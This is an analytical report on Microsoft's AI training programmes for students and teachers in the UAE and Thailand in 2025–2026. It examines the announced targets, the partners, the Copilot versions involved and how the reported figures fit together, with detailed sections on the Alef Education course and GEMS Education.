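# Microsoft's AI education programmes in the United Arab Emirates and Thailand, 2025–2026

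## What Microsoft announced and who runs the schools

Microsoft runs training programmes in artificial intelligence (AI) for school pupils, university students and teachers in the United Arab Emirates and Thailand. It announced most of them in 2025, jointly with ministries, school regulators and, in the UAE, GEMS Education, the country's largest private school operator. The programmes are mainly online courses and workshops, with certificates for people who pass, and some schools also receive Microsoft's AI software. The UAE programmes and the Thai course for teachers belong to Microsoft Elevate, a worldwide programme that the company began in 2025 to supply AI training, certificates and some software to schools, colleges and nonprofits.

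### The announcements of 2025

The Thai programme came first. In April 2025 the Thai government, through its Ministry of Digital Economy and Society, and Microsoft launched THAI Academy, which offers AI training to the general public. Microsoft aimed to reach more than one million Thais by the end of that year and counted 35 public and private partners. Schools were a fairly small part of the plan at this stage. It had separate branches for civil servants, job seekers, small businesses and freelancers, while the Ministry of Education's part was AI training for 4,500 teachers, who would pass it on to more than 400,000 pupils, or about ninety each.

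An education branch, THAI Academy – AI in Education, followed in June, this time with the Ministry of Education and the Ministry of Higher Education, Science, Research and Innovation (MHESI) as partners. Its school lessons were to run on the national digital learning platform, and Microsoft said they would first reach more than 600,000 high school students. AI for Teachers, a national course, opened online on 15 October, and at the end of that month Microsoft (2025) announced a target of 150,000 primary, secondary and vocational teachers within a year.

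Microsoft made its UAE announcements within a single week in November 2025. On 3 November, Microsoft (2025) set out how it would spend $15.2 billion in the country between 2023 and 2029, about two-thirds of it on data centres and their equipment. It also promised to train 175,000 students and 39,000 teachers. A few days later it launched Microsoft Elevate UAE, with a target of more than 250,000 students, staff and faculty. Both figures count towards a pledge it had made a year earlier to train one million people in the UAE, including government employees, by the end of 2027.

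These headline numbers were targets when the organisers announced them. The organisers also reported the results, in 2026. Microsoft and the Thai Ministry of Education declared AI for Teachers a success, and in July Microsoft and Alef Education, an education technology company based in Abu Dhabi, reported that 25,000 educators across the UAE had been trained, according to Zawya's *Alef Education, Microsoft empower 25,000 educators across UAE*.

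The programmes came to wide notice on 2 January 2026 through a New York Times article, *As Schools Embrace A.I. Tools, Skeptics Raise Concerns* (Singer, 2026). It opened with Microsoft's promise of AI "tools and training" for "more than 200,000" students and teachers in the UAE, and also mentioned the free lessons for Thai students and the course for 150,000 Thai teachers. The article presented these programmes as part of a general rush to bring AI into schools. Within weeks of the UAE announcement, a financial company in Kazakhstan had arranged for 165,000 educators there to get a school version of OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Elon Musk's company xAI had agreed to build a tutoring system for more than a million students in El Salvador. The Bangkok Post carried the article four days after it first appeared.

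The phrase "more than 200,000" is Singer's. It fits both of Microsoft's own figures from that week, which were 214,000 (the total of students and teachers in its investment post) and "more than 250,000" (in the Elevate launch). The words "tools and training" could be misread to mean that all 200,000 people were to receive software.

### Access, training and certificates

A programme of this kind can give people access to software, training courses on AI or the software, and certificates for passing those courses. Microsoft often calls the certificates credentials. The number of people who receive each can differ widely. In the Elevate UAE announcement, nearly everyone in the headline figure was to get training. Microsoft gave only one figure for software access, "almost 10,000 teachers and students in private schools". It also promised AI agents to the GEMS schools, without saying how many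 people would use them. For certificates, it gave a figure of over 58,000 learners on Skills Spot, an online platform with courses for software developers as well as students and educators. It did not make clear whether those learners had already passed or were expected to.

The software in question is chiefly Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. A user types a request in ordinary language and Copilot answers, drafts a text or summarises a document. The company sells several products under the one name, and it distinguishes three of them for schools in Microsoft's *Understand Copilot options in education*:

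- Copilot Chat is a chat service that costs eligible schools nothing extra. Pupils or staff sign in with a school account, and the school manages the service. It draws on the web for its answers and does not work inside Word, Excel or PowerPoint.
- Microsoft 365 Copilot is a paid licence on top of the school's ordinary subscription. It works inside the Office programs and can draw on the school's own material, such as emails, files and meetings.
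- Consumer Copilot is the version that anyone can use at home with a personal account. The school has no control over it, and Microsoft advises schools not to count it as part of a managed deployment.

A teacher with Copilot Chat can ask for ten questions on photosynthesis and copy them into a worksheet. With the paid licence, the teacher can have Copilot write the worksheet in Word from last term's lesson files. Microsoft lists the academic licence at $18 per user per month on its page for education customers. For business customers, the difference between free and paid has become smaller, since Microsoft now includes Copilot in Outlook whether or not they buy the extra licence.

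Microsoft did not specify in its Elevate UAE announcement which version of Copilot the 10,000 people would receive. Paid licences for all of them would cost a little over $2 million a year at list price, but eligible schools can already turn on Copilot Chat for free.

In these programmes, an AI agent is a version of the assistant set up for one task, such as planning lessons in a given subject. Elsewhere in the AI industry, the word usually means a system that carries out long tasks by itself. Business users without the paid version of Copilot get only limited access to agents. GEMS was to receive agents built for its schools. In Thailand, the Ministry of Education planned to add chatbots and agents to its learning platform to help teachers adapt lesson plans.

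Microsoft also promised access to Learning Accelerators, which are classroom tools for practising and assessing particular skills. In Reading Progress, for example, pupils record themselves reading aloud, the teacher marks the recording, and the software collects the results so that the teacher can follow each child's fluency over time. Microsoft says other tools in the set coach pupils in web searching and public speaking, or help teachers write mathematics quizzes. Learning Accelerators are also included in Office 365 A1, Microsoft's free basic subscription for schools. For a school that already uses Microsoft's software, the promised access may therefore amount to help with using tools it already has.

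Training is also free to the user, and much of it is open to everybody. THAI Academy is built around more than 200 online courses on AI Skills Navigator, a Microsoft website open to any learner. The government partnerships help the training reach large numbers of people through a place on an official learning platform, credit towards a degree, or a ministry's invitation to its teachers. How much a partnership can add depends on who controls the schools, which differs greatly between the two countries.

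### Schools in the UAE

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, and two levels of government share responsibility for its schools. The federal Ministry of Education runs the public schools, including their curricula, staff and buildings, and sets some rules that apply to every school in the country. For example, the UAE Ministry of Education's *New school calendar for Academic Year 2025-2026* (2025) set the terms and holidays for both public and private schools. When some private schools in Dubai announced their own October holidays for the following year, the emirate's regulator told schools to keep to the federal dates, according to Dubai Eye's *KHDA reminds Dubai private schools to follow unified academic calendar*.

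That regulator is the Knowledge and Human Development Authority (KHDA), which oversees private education in Dubai and inspects its schools. In Abu Dhabi, the Department of Education and Knowledge (ADEK) licenses and oversees private schools, according to the UAE Government's *Private schools in the UAE*. Sharjah also has a private education authority. Private schools in the other emirates apply to the federal ministry for licences.

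Private schools teach most of the country's children. The ministry told a press briefing that more than 1.277 million pupils were in over 1,180 public and private schools at the start of the 2026–27 school year (Aletihad, *Ministry of Education announces readiness of education system for 2026-2027 academic year*, 2026). Dubai's private schools had 406,563 of them, nearly a third, according to the KHDA count in Saseendran's *KHDA* (2026). Sharjah's 130 private schools have another 208,617, according to *Data and Statistics* from SPEA, the emirate's private education authority. Private schools in these two emirates therefore teach almost half of the country's pupils, not counting those in Abu Dhabi, where ADEK counted 220 private schools in October 2025.

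The ministry did not say at that briefing how many pupils were in public and private schools. An older official count, in Dubai Eye's *Over 290,000 UAE public school students set for new academic year*, suggests that a little under a quarter of today's pupils attend public schools. Statista's *Number of high school students in the United Arab Emirates* is fairly consistent with this, giving a private share of more than 70 percent for 2017–18. By this estimate, about three in four pupils attend private schools, whose owners hire the teachers and choose much of the software. Dubai's private schools employed 27,284 teachers in 2024–25, according to KHDA data that the Dubai Media Office published.

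An agreement with the federal Ministry of Education alone would thus miss most classrooms, and Microsoft's choice of partners reflects this. Microsoft named GEMS, ADEK and KHDA as partners for the 175,000 students and 39,000 teachers in its investment post. It named what it called the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy, and Remote Work Applications as its partner for the national training plan in the Elevate launch. This is the office of a minister of state whose job is to promote AI across government and the economy, and it has no schools or teachers. The Elevate announcement mentions the Ministry of Education only once, in the closing paragraphs, as a partner in unspecified initiatives.

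The education authorities also have their own AI plans, which make it harder to tell what Microsoft has added. The federal ministry introduced AI as a formal subject in all grades of public schools in 2025. *Ministry of Education Showcases Latest Digital Innovations at GITEX Global 2025* (UAE Ministry of Education, 2025) describes a lesson-planning platform and an AI ethics course for children aged seven to ten, both from the ministry's own educators, and does not mention Microsoft. The ministry's training for teachers in 2026–27 includes an AI programme designed with a Dubai university. ADEK (2026) announced plans for AI frameworks, curriculum materials and training for pupils and teachers in Abu Dhabi's private schools, without naming a supplier. A teacher in the UAE could easily take AI courses from two or three of these sources in one year, and each organiser could count that teacher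 in its total.

### Schools in Thailand

Thailand has a more centralised system. The Ministry of Education works through several offices, including the Office of the Basic Education Commission (OBEC) for state primary and secondary schools, the Office of the Vocational Education Commission (OVEC) for vocational colleges, and a third commission, OPEC, for private schools. Microsoft can therefore reach teachers nationwide through a few offices in Bangkok, whereas in the UAE it has to deal with regulators and school owners in each emirate. AI for Teachers, for example, is open to Thai teachers of every subject and grade, whichever office their school comes under.

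Two expert bodies joined the teachers' course as partners. The Institute for the Promotion of Teaching Science and Technology (IPST) develops curricula and teaching materials for science and technology. Under THAI Academy, it had already agreed to work with Microsoft and NECTEC, a national computing research centre, to add Microsoft's introductory AI material to the AI literacy curriculum for grades 4 to 12. AI literacy means knowing what AI systems do, where they fail and how to use them responsibly. This agreement may prove the most lasting of the Thai arrangements, since a curriculum reaches pupils whose teachers never sign up for a course. The other partner, the Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), is a digital-economy agency outside the education ministry.

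MHESI oversees universities. In the education branch of THAI Academy, it supports short AI modules that students from any discipline can count towards their general education credits, and delivers them through a national platform that includes Microsoft's course content. A National AI Committee under the prime minister sits above all these bodies, with a national target of AI literacy for more than 10 million citizens.

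Microsoft announced targets of 150,000 teachers and 600,000 high school students in Thailand without saying how many of each the country has, so readers cannot work out from its figures what share of either group it meant to reach.

### Press releases and missing contracts

Nearly everything public about the four programmes comes from the organisations that run them. The main sources are posts on Microsoft's corporate blog and releases from its Thai office, which include statements by Thai ministers and officials. Government media offices have published a few more releases, but these tend to repeat Microsoft's numbers. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed reviews Microsoft’s plans* gives the same figures as Microsoft's investment post, 175,000 students and 39,000 teachers. The government's willingness to endorse these figures gives them some weight, but nobody had recounted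 the students and teachers.

No contract or memorandum for any of the programmes appears to be public. Microsoft mentioned training agreements with two Emirati institutions, the Higher Colleges of Technology and UAE University, but did not publish their terms. A contract would normally have to specify who pays, which version of Copilot a school gets, how long free access lasts and what the company may do with pupils' data, all of which a press release can leave out.

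## The UAE's national training plan for students and teachers

No contract is available to consult, so the fullest description of the UAE plan is the announcement Microsoft published when it launched Elevate UAE in November 2025. It describes separate arrangements, each with its own partner. Some have a target and a deadline, and others have neither.

### The parts of the plan

The arrangement with the AI ministry comes closest to a national programme. Microsoft promised to train more than 30,000 educators and 70,000 students across the country over the following year. It did not say whether the students were at school or university, how long the training would last, or what they would have to do to finish it.

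| Partner or group | People | What Microsoft promised or reported |
|---|---|---|
| AI ministry | More than 30,000 educators and 70,000 students, within a year | Training |
| GEMS Education | 10,000 teachers and 150,000 students | Training, Copilot workshops and AI agents |
| Private schools, not named | Almost 10,000 teachers and students | Access to Copilot and Learning Accelerators |
| Skills Spot | Over 58,000 learners | Certificates |
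| INJAZ UAE and other nonprofits | No number | A course called AI Fundamentals |
| Higher Colleges of Technology and UAE University | No number | Agreements on training |
| MBZUAI | No number | A research fellowship |
| Emirati graduates | No number | Technical training in building AI models |

Microsoft attributed the 58,000 learners to the Skills Spot platform. In the same short paragraph, it named INJAZ UAE, which prepares young people for work, as an example of the nonprofits through which it delivers AI Fundamentals, but it gave no figure for that course.

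The university arrangements are even vaguer. The Higher Colleges of Technology, a group of federal colleges for applied subjects, and UAE University each have an agreement "focused on training" for students and teaching staff. MBZUAI, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, had won a research fellowship from what Microsoft called its Economic AI Institute. Microsoft listed this among its training programmes, although a fellowship mainly supports research and may not train any students. Microsoft's other recent project with MBZUAI also involves research. In February 2025, they and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, set up a foundation to research and promote responsible AI.

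The course for Emirati graduates is meant to teach them to develop and train AI models, while nearly everything else in the plan is about using such models. A course of this kind is probably small.

The headline target of more than 250,000 covers "students, staff, and faculty", and "faculty" normally means university teachers, so some of the 70,000 students and 30,000 educators may be at universities. If they are all in schools, the university agreements add to the total, but nobody outside Microsoft and the universities can tell by how much.

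### How the totals fit together

Microsoft gave two totals for education in the same week without explaining how it calculated either, so the sums here are inferred from its figures. The investment post's total is 214,000 (175,000 students and 39,000 teachers). The Elevate announcement's total is "more than 250,000". That fits the sum of the AI ministry's 30,000 educators and 70,000 students and the GEMS schools' 10,000 teachers and 150,000 students, which is 260,000. The 58,000 Skills Spot learners would bring the sum to 318,000, so Microsoft probably left them out of its total or had already counted them in another group.

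Adding the two totals would probably count the same people twice. In its investment post, Microsoft said it would announce "new steps in this area" that Thursday, and the Elevate launch was that announcement. The teacher numbers are also close, at 39,000 in the investment post and 40,000 in the Elevate announcement. If GEMS accounts for 10,000 teachers in each, that leaves 29,000 with ADEK and KHDA in the first and 30,000 with the AI ministry in the second. These are most likely the same teachers, listed under a different partner.

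The number of students did change. Excluding the 150,000 at GEMS, it rose from 25,000 in the first post to 70,000 in the second. Microsoft may have added 45,000 students between Monday and Thursday, but more likely the first figure covered only the private schools of Abu Dhabi and Dubai, while the second covered the whole country. Either way, about 60 percent of the people in the larger total are teachers and students at GEMS, a private school company, and the part that Microsoft described as national makes up less than 40 percent.

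The almost 10,000 people in private schools who were to get Copilot and Learning Accelerators are only about 4 percent of the 260,000, so the plan is mostly one of training. (This group is easily confused with the 10,000 GEMS teachers, who are all teachers and were to get training.)

The press release for the launch event, which Arabian Reseller published as *Microsoft Advances the UAE’s AI Ambition with Microsoft Elevate Programme*, made the plan sound broader. In it, Microsoft promised expanded programmes for "all education institutions" in the country, and its UAE general manager spoke of "empowering educators with Copilot". Computer Weekly's *Microsoft strengthens UAE’s AI ambitions with launch of Elevate programme* then described the plan as "expanded access to tools and training for institutions nationwide". Offering something to every school does not commit Microsoft to supplying every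 school, and in the detailed announcement Microsoft committed to software only for the 10,000.

### The AI ministry's role

In November 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Crown Prince of Dubai that the company would train one million people in the UAE. Omar Sultan Al Olama, the minister of state who heads the AI ministry, was present. According to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed meets with Brad Smith* (2024), Al Olama said the programme would help make AI "accessible and relevant to every resident", government agency and business.

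His job is much wider than running schools, and Microsoft is not the only company helping him with it. Google's *AI for All* announced a skills programme with the same office, which is to run throughout 2026 and is also meant for everyone in the country.

The minister has argued that AI systems that can reason and act bring new risks, and that one way to limit these is to avoid concentrating the use of AI in one company or one part of the world. This gives him a reason to prefer several suppliers. Al Bayan's *الإمارات ومايكروسوفت.. شراكة 25 عاماً تقود التحول الذكي* (2026) reported his comments in October, from a programme called Majlis Microsoft on which he appeared with Amr Kamel, Microsoft's general manager in the UAE. He was speaking about AI in general, and his argument does not necessarily extend to who trains teachers.

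Microsoft said only that it would work "in close collaboration" with the ministry. The ministry could lend the training official backing and introduce Microsoft to other parts of the government. But it would still need the cooperation of the bodies that run or regulate the schools, which were the ones that took part when a large course for teachers finally began in May 2026.

### The Alef Education course

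Alef Education, an Abu Dhabi company that sells online learning software to schools, ran the course with Microsoft from 11 May to 30 June 2026. About 25,000 educators in 710 schools took part, according to Aletihad. That is roughly 35 educators per school. The 710 schools are about three-fifths of the more than 1,180 that the Ministry of Education counted a few months later.

The course reached schools through the Ministry of Education, ADEK, KHDA and SPEA, and through private schools themselves. These four bodies cover the public schools and the private schools of the three largest emirates. Microsoft had not named SPEA, Sharjah's authority, as a partner in November. The list does not include the AI ministry, but the organisers said the course supported the UAE's national AI strategy for 2031.

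Teachers took the course online through Alef Academy, the company's own training platform. Middle East AI News' *UAE trains 25,000 teachers in AI in seven weeks* (2026) credits the platform for so many teachers taking the course so quickly, since it already served around 84,000 educators in the UAE, Indonesia and Morocco. Microsoft supplied the curriculum framework through Elevate. This division of work is sensible because Alef already had the accounts and the connection to schools, which Microsoft would have needed much longer to build by itself.

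The organisers described the course content only in general terms, as the use of AI in teaching and school administration. Yvonne Chebib, who leads Microsoft's public-sector business in the UAE, said the course gave teachers practical skills for the classroom and "day-to-day school operations". Geoffrey Alphonso, Alef's chief executive, said teachers should be able to use the technology responsibly. Neither gave the number of hours or mentioned a test. The seven-week course could have consisted of weekly lessons with assignments, or of a single afternoon session that each teacher could take at any time in that period.

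An earlier round of training gives a better idea of what Microsoft teaches. In April 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced online sessions in English and Arabic for teachers and students aged 14 to 18 at Dubai's private schools. Students would see how AI works in products they already used, such as Copilot and the game Minecraft, and learn where to find free courses. Teachers would try Copilot and other Microsoft tools, including Reading Coach, which helps pupils practise reading aloud, and learn about using AI safely and responsibly in class. The sessions largely introduced Microsoft's own products. The Alef course may have been more general, but it also drew on Microsoft's programme.

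It is also unclear how many of the 25,000 finished. Aletihad wrote that the programme had "upskilled" them, while Middle East AI News, in an article written with AI assistance, wrote that they "completed" the training. Emarat Al Youm also reported in its headline, *25 ألف معلم ينجزون برنامجاً تدريبياً في الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), that 25,000 teachers had completed a programme. But according to the text of that article, which comes from the state news agency, it was Alef that completed a programme for about 25,000 teachers. All these articles rely on what the two companies told the press. The safest reading is that about 25,000 people took part and an unknown share finished.

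Some of them may not be teachers, since Alphonso spoke of "teachers and school staff" and the lessons on administration would also suit office staff. That would still be consistent with Microsoft's target, which was for "educators".

If the course counts towards the 30,000 educators whom Microsoft promised to train within a year, it reached about five-sixths of that target in seven weeks. The organisers did not publicly link the two numbers, but the course was part of Elevate and fell within the promised year, so Microsoft probably counts it. It could also count towards the 39,000 teachers in the investment post, as ADEK and KHDA both took part. Private schools could join, so the 25,000 may include GEMS teachers. If so, adding this course's figure to a later one from GEMS would count some teachers twice.

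### The 70,000 students

The year promised for the plan ended in November 2026. By early December, no count of the students trained under it had been found. The Alef course was for school staff, so it cannot supply that figure.

Microsoft may have reached many students without reporting it. It had held sessions for pupils in Dubai before, and other students may have used its open online courses. But a student taking one of these courses may not have to name a school, or even a country, so it would be hard to count how many took one because of the agreement with the AI ministry.

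A student count could also include pupils whose teachers took the training and passed it on, as in the original Thai plan. The 25,000 participants in the Alef course would need to teach fewer than three pupils each to reach 70,000. Such a count would be very weak evidence of what students had learned. If Microsoft publishes a figure later, it should therefore specify whether the students took a course themselves.

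Some delay would be understandable, because the Iran war that year put the Gulf's technology plans in doubt, as Warner (2026) noted in *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf*. The war may have delayed school training too, as the teachers' course began only in May, half a year after the announcement.

In October 2026 Kamel told Al Bayan that 26 percent of AI users in the UAE in a Microsoft survey belonged to a group the company calls frontier professionals. The worldwide share was 16 percent. The survey was part of Microsoft's annual study of work, so it covered people with jobs. It does not show whether students had received any training, or whether training explained the higher share among workers in the UAE.

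### The national AI curriculum

In May 2025, the UAE cabinet approved an AI subject for public schools, from kindergarten to grade 12. Lessons began with the 2025–26 school year. Pupils learn basic concepts, such as what data and algorithms are, the uses of AI, and the ethical questions it raises. The Ministry of Education added the lessons to an existing computing subject, so schools did not have to lengthen the day.

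The ministry runs this curriculum separately from Microsoft's training. The closest link between the two is the Alef course, which Middle East AI News connected with the government's 2025 instructions to bring AI into schools. The ministry helped offer the course to teachers, and public school teachers could take it while their pupils were in the first year of the new subject.

The curriculum teaches children about AI over many years, while the Alef course taught adults to use AI in their own work and lasted at most seven weeks. The course could help an Arabic or history teacher who will never teach the new subject but wants help with lesson plans. A computing teacher who has to explain to ten-year-olds how a machine learns from examples would need more training.

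The AI curriculum is for public schools, whereas GEMS, ADEK and KHDA gave Microsoft access mainly to private ones. Private schools may follow the British, Indian or American curriculum, and how much their pupils learn about AI depends on that curriculum and on the school, so Microsoft's training could make more of a difference there. Public school pupils would have had AI lessons in 2025–26 with or without Microsoft, so it would be misleading to credit the company with their AI literacy.

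Unlike Thailand, the UAE has no known agreement to put Microsoft's material into its curriculum. After the 12-month training plan ends, its effect on public schools will depend mostly on what their teachers remember and use.

### The pledge to train one million people

The student and teacher targets are part of Microsoft's pledge to train one million people by the end of 2027. When Smith made the pledge, he said the training would help people across the economy "to get the most from our technology". The training was to include leaders, software developers and general users. Microsoft has since set a higher target in Saudi Arabia, where it aims to help a further three million people gain AI skills by 2030 (Microsoft, 2026).

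The UAE government has sometimes described the programme more narrowly. In April 2025, Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed Meets Participants of 1 Million AI Talents* (2025) presented it as an initiative to give "government teams" AI skills by 2027. More than 50 government bodies joined the launch session, and the first group included hundreds of employees. They could choose among four tracks, ranging from AI for Everyone to AI for Leaders, and study online or in person. But when Microsoft announced its sessions for Dubai schools that same week, it described them as a step towards the same target of one million people.

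Microsoft's wider version is easier to reconcile with the numbers because its target for government employees is only 120,000. It is unclear when the initiative for these employees began. In its investment post, Microsoft said it had launched the initiative a month earlier at a technology fair in Dubai, but a few days later, in the Elevate announcement, it said the launch was the year before. The Dubai government had already mentioned a plan for 100,000 employees in November 2024, so the larger figure may be an extension of that plan.

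The 260,000 students and teachers and the 120,000 government employees add up to 380,000 people. Microsoft also planned to certify 55,000 federal employees through courses it developed with G42, but it called this the "next phase" of its work with the government, so they may already be among the 120,000. If they are not, and the 58,000 Skills Spot learners are also separate, the groups with published numbers total 493,000. So even with no overlap, about half of the million would have to come from elsewhere, presumably from private companies and members of the public who take free online courses.

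There is no known running count towards the million either. In November 2025, a year after the pledge, Microsoft wrote that it was "well on" its way to meeting and exceeding the goal, but gave no number. The deadline is still a year away, so the lack of a count does not mean the company is behind.

Whether the pledge succeeds will depend partly on what counts as training. The programmes that Microsoft has linked to it range from online sessions for 14-year-olds to leadership courses for senior officials. Microsoft developed the leadership courses with the business school INSEAD, and 1,200 people had taken them by November 2025. Microsoft has also described the million as both "people" and "learners". A teacher who attended a session in Dubai in 2025 and took the Alef course in 2026 is one person, but could easily appear as two learners in the records of two platforms.

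## GEMS Education and its 160,000 teachers and pupils

The largest group in Microsoft's UAE figures is the 10,000 teachers and 150,000 students at GEMS Education, a family-run company that began in 1959 with one school in a private home in Dubai. The student target seems to be the group's total enrolment. Baz Nijjar runs the group's AI work across 47 schools and 150,000 students, according to GESS Dubai's *Baz Nijjar*, a speaker profile for an education trade fair.

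### From free resources to an AI programme

GEMS was a Microsoft customer long before this. In 2018 Microsoft signed a memorandum of understanding with the group that gave its teachers and pupils free use of training resources Microsoft already offered to schools. Minecraft, a building game that Microsoft owns, was to become part of the core curriculum. The companies also planned to assess whether AI products could be useful in class, including Cortana, a voice assistant that Microsoft has since retired.

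A cloud agreement followed in July 2021. GEMS had written some of its own software, including a school management system, and planned to develop more on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Microsoft (2021) called GEMS one of its largest education users worldwide, with more than 230,000 students, parents and staff on its services. With so many people already on Microsoft's systems, GEMS could add Copilot without changing supplier, which probably made Microsoft the easy choice for AI training.

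That training began on a small scale. Connector's *GEMS Education And Microsoft Team Up* describes a July 2024 plan to give face-to-face lessons from that September to about 5,000 people: students aged 16 to 18, teachers and support staff. Other teachers, and students aged 13 and over, could use the materials online, and school leaders would attend Copilot workshops.

In mid-2025 GEMS Education extended the programme to all its schools. At the top of its announcement, GEMS wrote that more than 5,000 students and educators were "already trained", but further down it wrote that more than 5,000 students and staff had "already begun their training". The second version is safer, and it means that GEMS had started training about as many people as it planned to and that an unknown number had finished.

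Those 5,000 people are about 3 percent of the 160,000 that Microsoft announced as its target that November. Microsoft promised, without setting a deadline, to expand "training programs" for this group, which could mean merely offering everyone a course.

### What staff and pupils receive

The main course covers what GEMS calls AI fluency, which seems to mean AI literacy plus some practice with the tools. It is for all teachers, support staff and students aged 13 and over. GEMS and Microsoft do not appear to have published a syllabus, the number of hours or a pass mark.

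The age limit makes the target of 150,000 students hard to interpret. A British-curriculum school has 15 year groups, from age three to 18, and only the top five consist entirely of pupils aged 13 or over. If all year groups were the same size, about 50,000 GEMS students would be old enough for the course. The other 100,000 could count towards the target only by doing something else, most likely taking ordinary lessons about AI.

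GEMS does teach such lessons. It said in 2025 that it was adding AI concepts to its British, American, Indian and International Baccalaureate curricula. Nijjar told Saseendran, in *Not just ChatGPT*, that children as young as three meet these concepts through storytelling and pattern recognition. A total that includes these children would be a poor measure of how many students can use an AI assistant or spot its mistakes, though the teaching may be good for their age.

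The programme for staff is largely about Copilot, which school leaders learn to use for administration. Ulysses Cortes Sanchez, who teaches coding and robotics at GEMS Dubai American Academy, uses the paid version for research, ideas for class activities and pictures for his presentations, according to Microsoft's *From exploration to transformation*. He also has AI draft separate plans for pupils who need more help or harder work, and says Copilot saves him "almost too much time". GEMS has promised wider access to Microsoft's AI products in all its schools without saying how many teachers will have a paid licence.

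GEMS would need to keep training staff, because so many are new each year. *Schools in the UAE look for best way to bring AI* (Nasir, 2025) reported that GEMS took on more than 1,700 teachers for its schools in the UAE and Qatar in August 2025, and 1,850 the year before. GEMS has roughly 10,000 teachers in the UAE, so perhaps one in six is new. A count of everyone who has ever taken the course would therefore soon exceed the number of trained teachers still working there.

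The agents are meant to help teachers plan lessons, set work at different levels for pupils in the same class, and check what pupils have understood before moving on. A mathematics agent, for example, might already hold the syllabus and the school's lesson format, so a teacher could ask for three versions of an exercise on fractions without supplying either. Whether this saves much time over ordinary Copilot depends on how good the stored material is. Microsoft's education specialists were to build the agents with GEMS.

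GEMS is also developing tools for Arabic, including translation, help with writing teaching materials, and language lessons inside Minecraft. These could be more useful than another general lesson planner, because most AI products work best in English and the group's pupils come from more than 176 countries.

The group's leaders have been fairly cautious about pupils' use of AI. Dino Varkey, its chief executive, told Nasir that take-home essays were now "the wrong type of assessment", and suggested that pupils use AI for research at home and then write in class by themselves. He also cited a warning from Baroness Spielman, chair of the group's council and a former chief inspector of schools in England, that typical use of AI leads to "cognitive debt", meaning that pupils retain less in long-term memory. The fluency course would make this problem worse if it taught pupils only to get answers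 faster.

### The School of Research and Innovation

The GEMS School of Research and Innovation opened in Dubai Sports City in August 2025. GEMS had described it as a "living lab" where the group would try out new technology and train teachers, with digital systems built together with Microsoft. The school cost $100 million to build. Annual fees range from about $31,500 for the youngest children to $56,000 in year 12, according to The National (2025).

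The school planned to go only up to year six in its first year, and GEMS Education's *GEMS School of Research and Innovation* gives the pupils' ages as three to ten. None of them would have been old enough for the AI fluency course, but Khaleej Times' *Over Dh200,000 fees* (2025) described pupils building miniature Teslas, coding self-driving cars and talking to AI avatars.

This makes the school a good showcase for the wider programme but a rather poor test site, because a tool that works with its young children, specialist teachers and new campus may not work for 15-year-olds at one of the group's cheaper schools.

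### A 14-year-old's safety helmet

Microsoft's most detailed account of a pupil using its AI is about Noah Choucair, a 14-year-old in grade 8 at GEMS Dubai American Academy. He designed a helmet for construction workers, for whom heat stroke is a serious danger in the UAE. Sensors in the helmet measure the wearer's heart rate and body temperature and send the readings to an AI model, which is meant to work out when the worker needs a break and for how long.

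Choucair was still developing that model with Copilot and OpenAI's GPT when Microsoft interviewed him. He had little experience with electronics or Python. He asked GPT for wiring diagrams and step-by-step instructions, and used AI to write and debug the code. He then entered his prototype in a GEMS innovation competition, where someone from a Saudi construction company asked him to get in touch once he had a final version. Microsoft did not report any trial of the helmet on a worker.

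The story is good evidence that a motivated 14-year-old can use these tools to build something well beyond what he could have made alone. He said he could not have completed "even a fraction" of the project without them. It is harder to tell how much he learned. He said he makes a point of asking the AI why a problem came up, as well as how to fix it, which is a sensible way to learn. A teacher could check by breaking a connection in the helmet and asking him to find the fault without AI.

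The story is much weaker as evidence about the GEMS programme. Microsoft chose Choucair from a very large number of pupils, so his experience cannot show what a typical pupil does with Copilot. He also had a robotics centre at his school, a competition to enter and an idea he cared about, and much of the help he described came from GPT. Microsoft did not say whether he had taken any of its training. At 14 he was too young for the face-to-face lessons in the 2024 plan, although he could have used the online materials.

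### Reports from 2026 and other suppliers

Neither company appears to have published a count of GEMS staff or students trained in 2026, and the organisers of the Alef Education course gave no separate figure for GEMS teachers.

It is also unclear how widely teachers use the agents. In its mid-2025 announcement, GEMS said it was "rolling out" agents "across classrooms", but then described these as early pilots in selected schools, with a gradual rollout to start in the 2025–26 school year. In August 2025 Nijjar still spoke of agents that GEMS and Microsoft were developing, though he told Microsoft that GEMS used them to adapt material to each pupil. No figure for users or schools has followed. A year later, according to Palat in *GEMS Education to invest Dh2 billion, add 20,000 UAE school seats*, the group's chief education officer, Lisa Crausby, said GEMS would introduce AI carefully during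 2026–27 and that children under 13 would not use it in class.

The people quoted about the programme are mostly executives of the two companies; the others are the teacher and pupil whom Microsoft interviewed. School inspectors would be more independent. *GEMS Schools vs the Rest* (2026), from the school comparison site DubaiSchools.ai, reports that KHDA had rated 95 percent of the GEMS schools it had inspected in Dubai as good or better, compared with 72 percent of other private schools. But those ratings are for whole schools, and a good school with an AI programme may well have been good before it. An inspector's notes on how teachers use Copilot in lessons, or an anonymous staff survey, would be much better evidence.

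Microsoft is also one of several technology companies working with the group. In June 2026 GEMS signed an agreement with Oracle, an American software company, for free online courses in AI, data analysis and cloud computing. GEMS Education (2026) set a target of at least 11,000 learners over three years, half of whom should earn a certificate. This target is far smaller than Microsoft's but much easier to check, because at least 5,500 people should have certificates by mid-2029. Former pupils can also take the courses, and the agreement leaves GEMS free to work with Oracle's competitors.

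In September GEMS announced a partnership with Napster, an AI company, to make digital versions of its teachers that pupils can consult after school in several languages. Saseendran reported in *UAE's GEMS Education to roll out AI avatars of teachers* that the School of Research and Innovation would test them first and that GEMS wanted a working version by the end of 2026. GEMS had already invited other developers in 2025 to try their products in its schools, through a scheme that offers them anonymised school data, according to GEMS Education's *GEMS Global Education AI Hub launched to transform the future of learning*.

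GEMS plans to start GR8 School in 2027. Pupils will work at their own pace on an AI learning platform that tracks their progress, while teachers act as "human mentors" and step in when needed, according to Tes' *GEMS plans AI-led learning in schools from 2027* (2026). It will begin as a "school within a school" (GEMS Education, 2026).

With so many projects under way, it will be hard to attribute any later change in GEMS pupils' knowledge or exam results to Microsoft. Even counting "students trained in AI" would require separating Microsoft's courses from Oracle's.

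### Fee-paying and public school pupils

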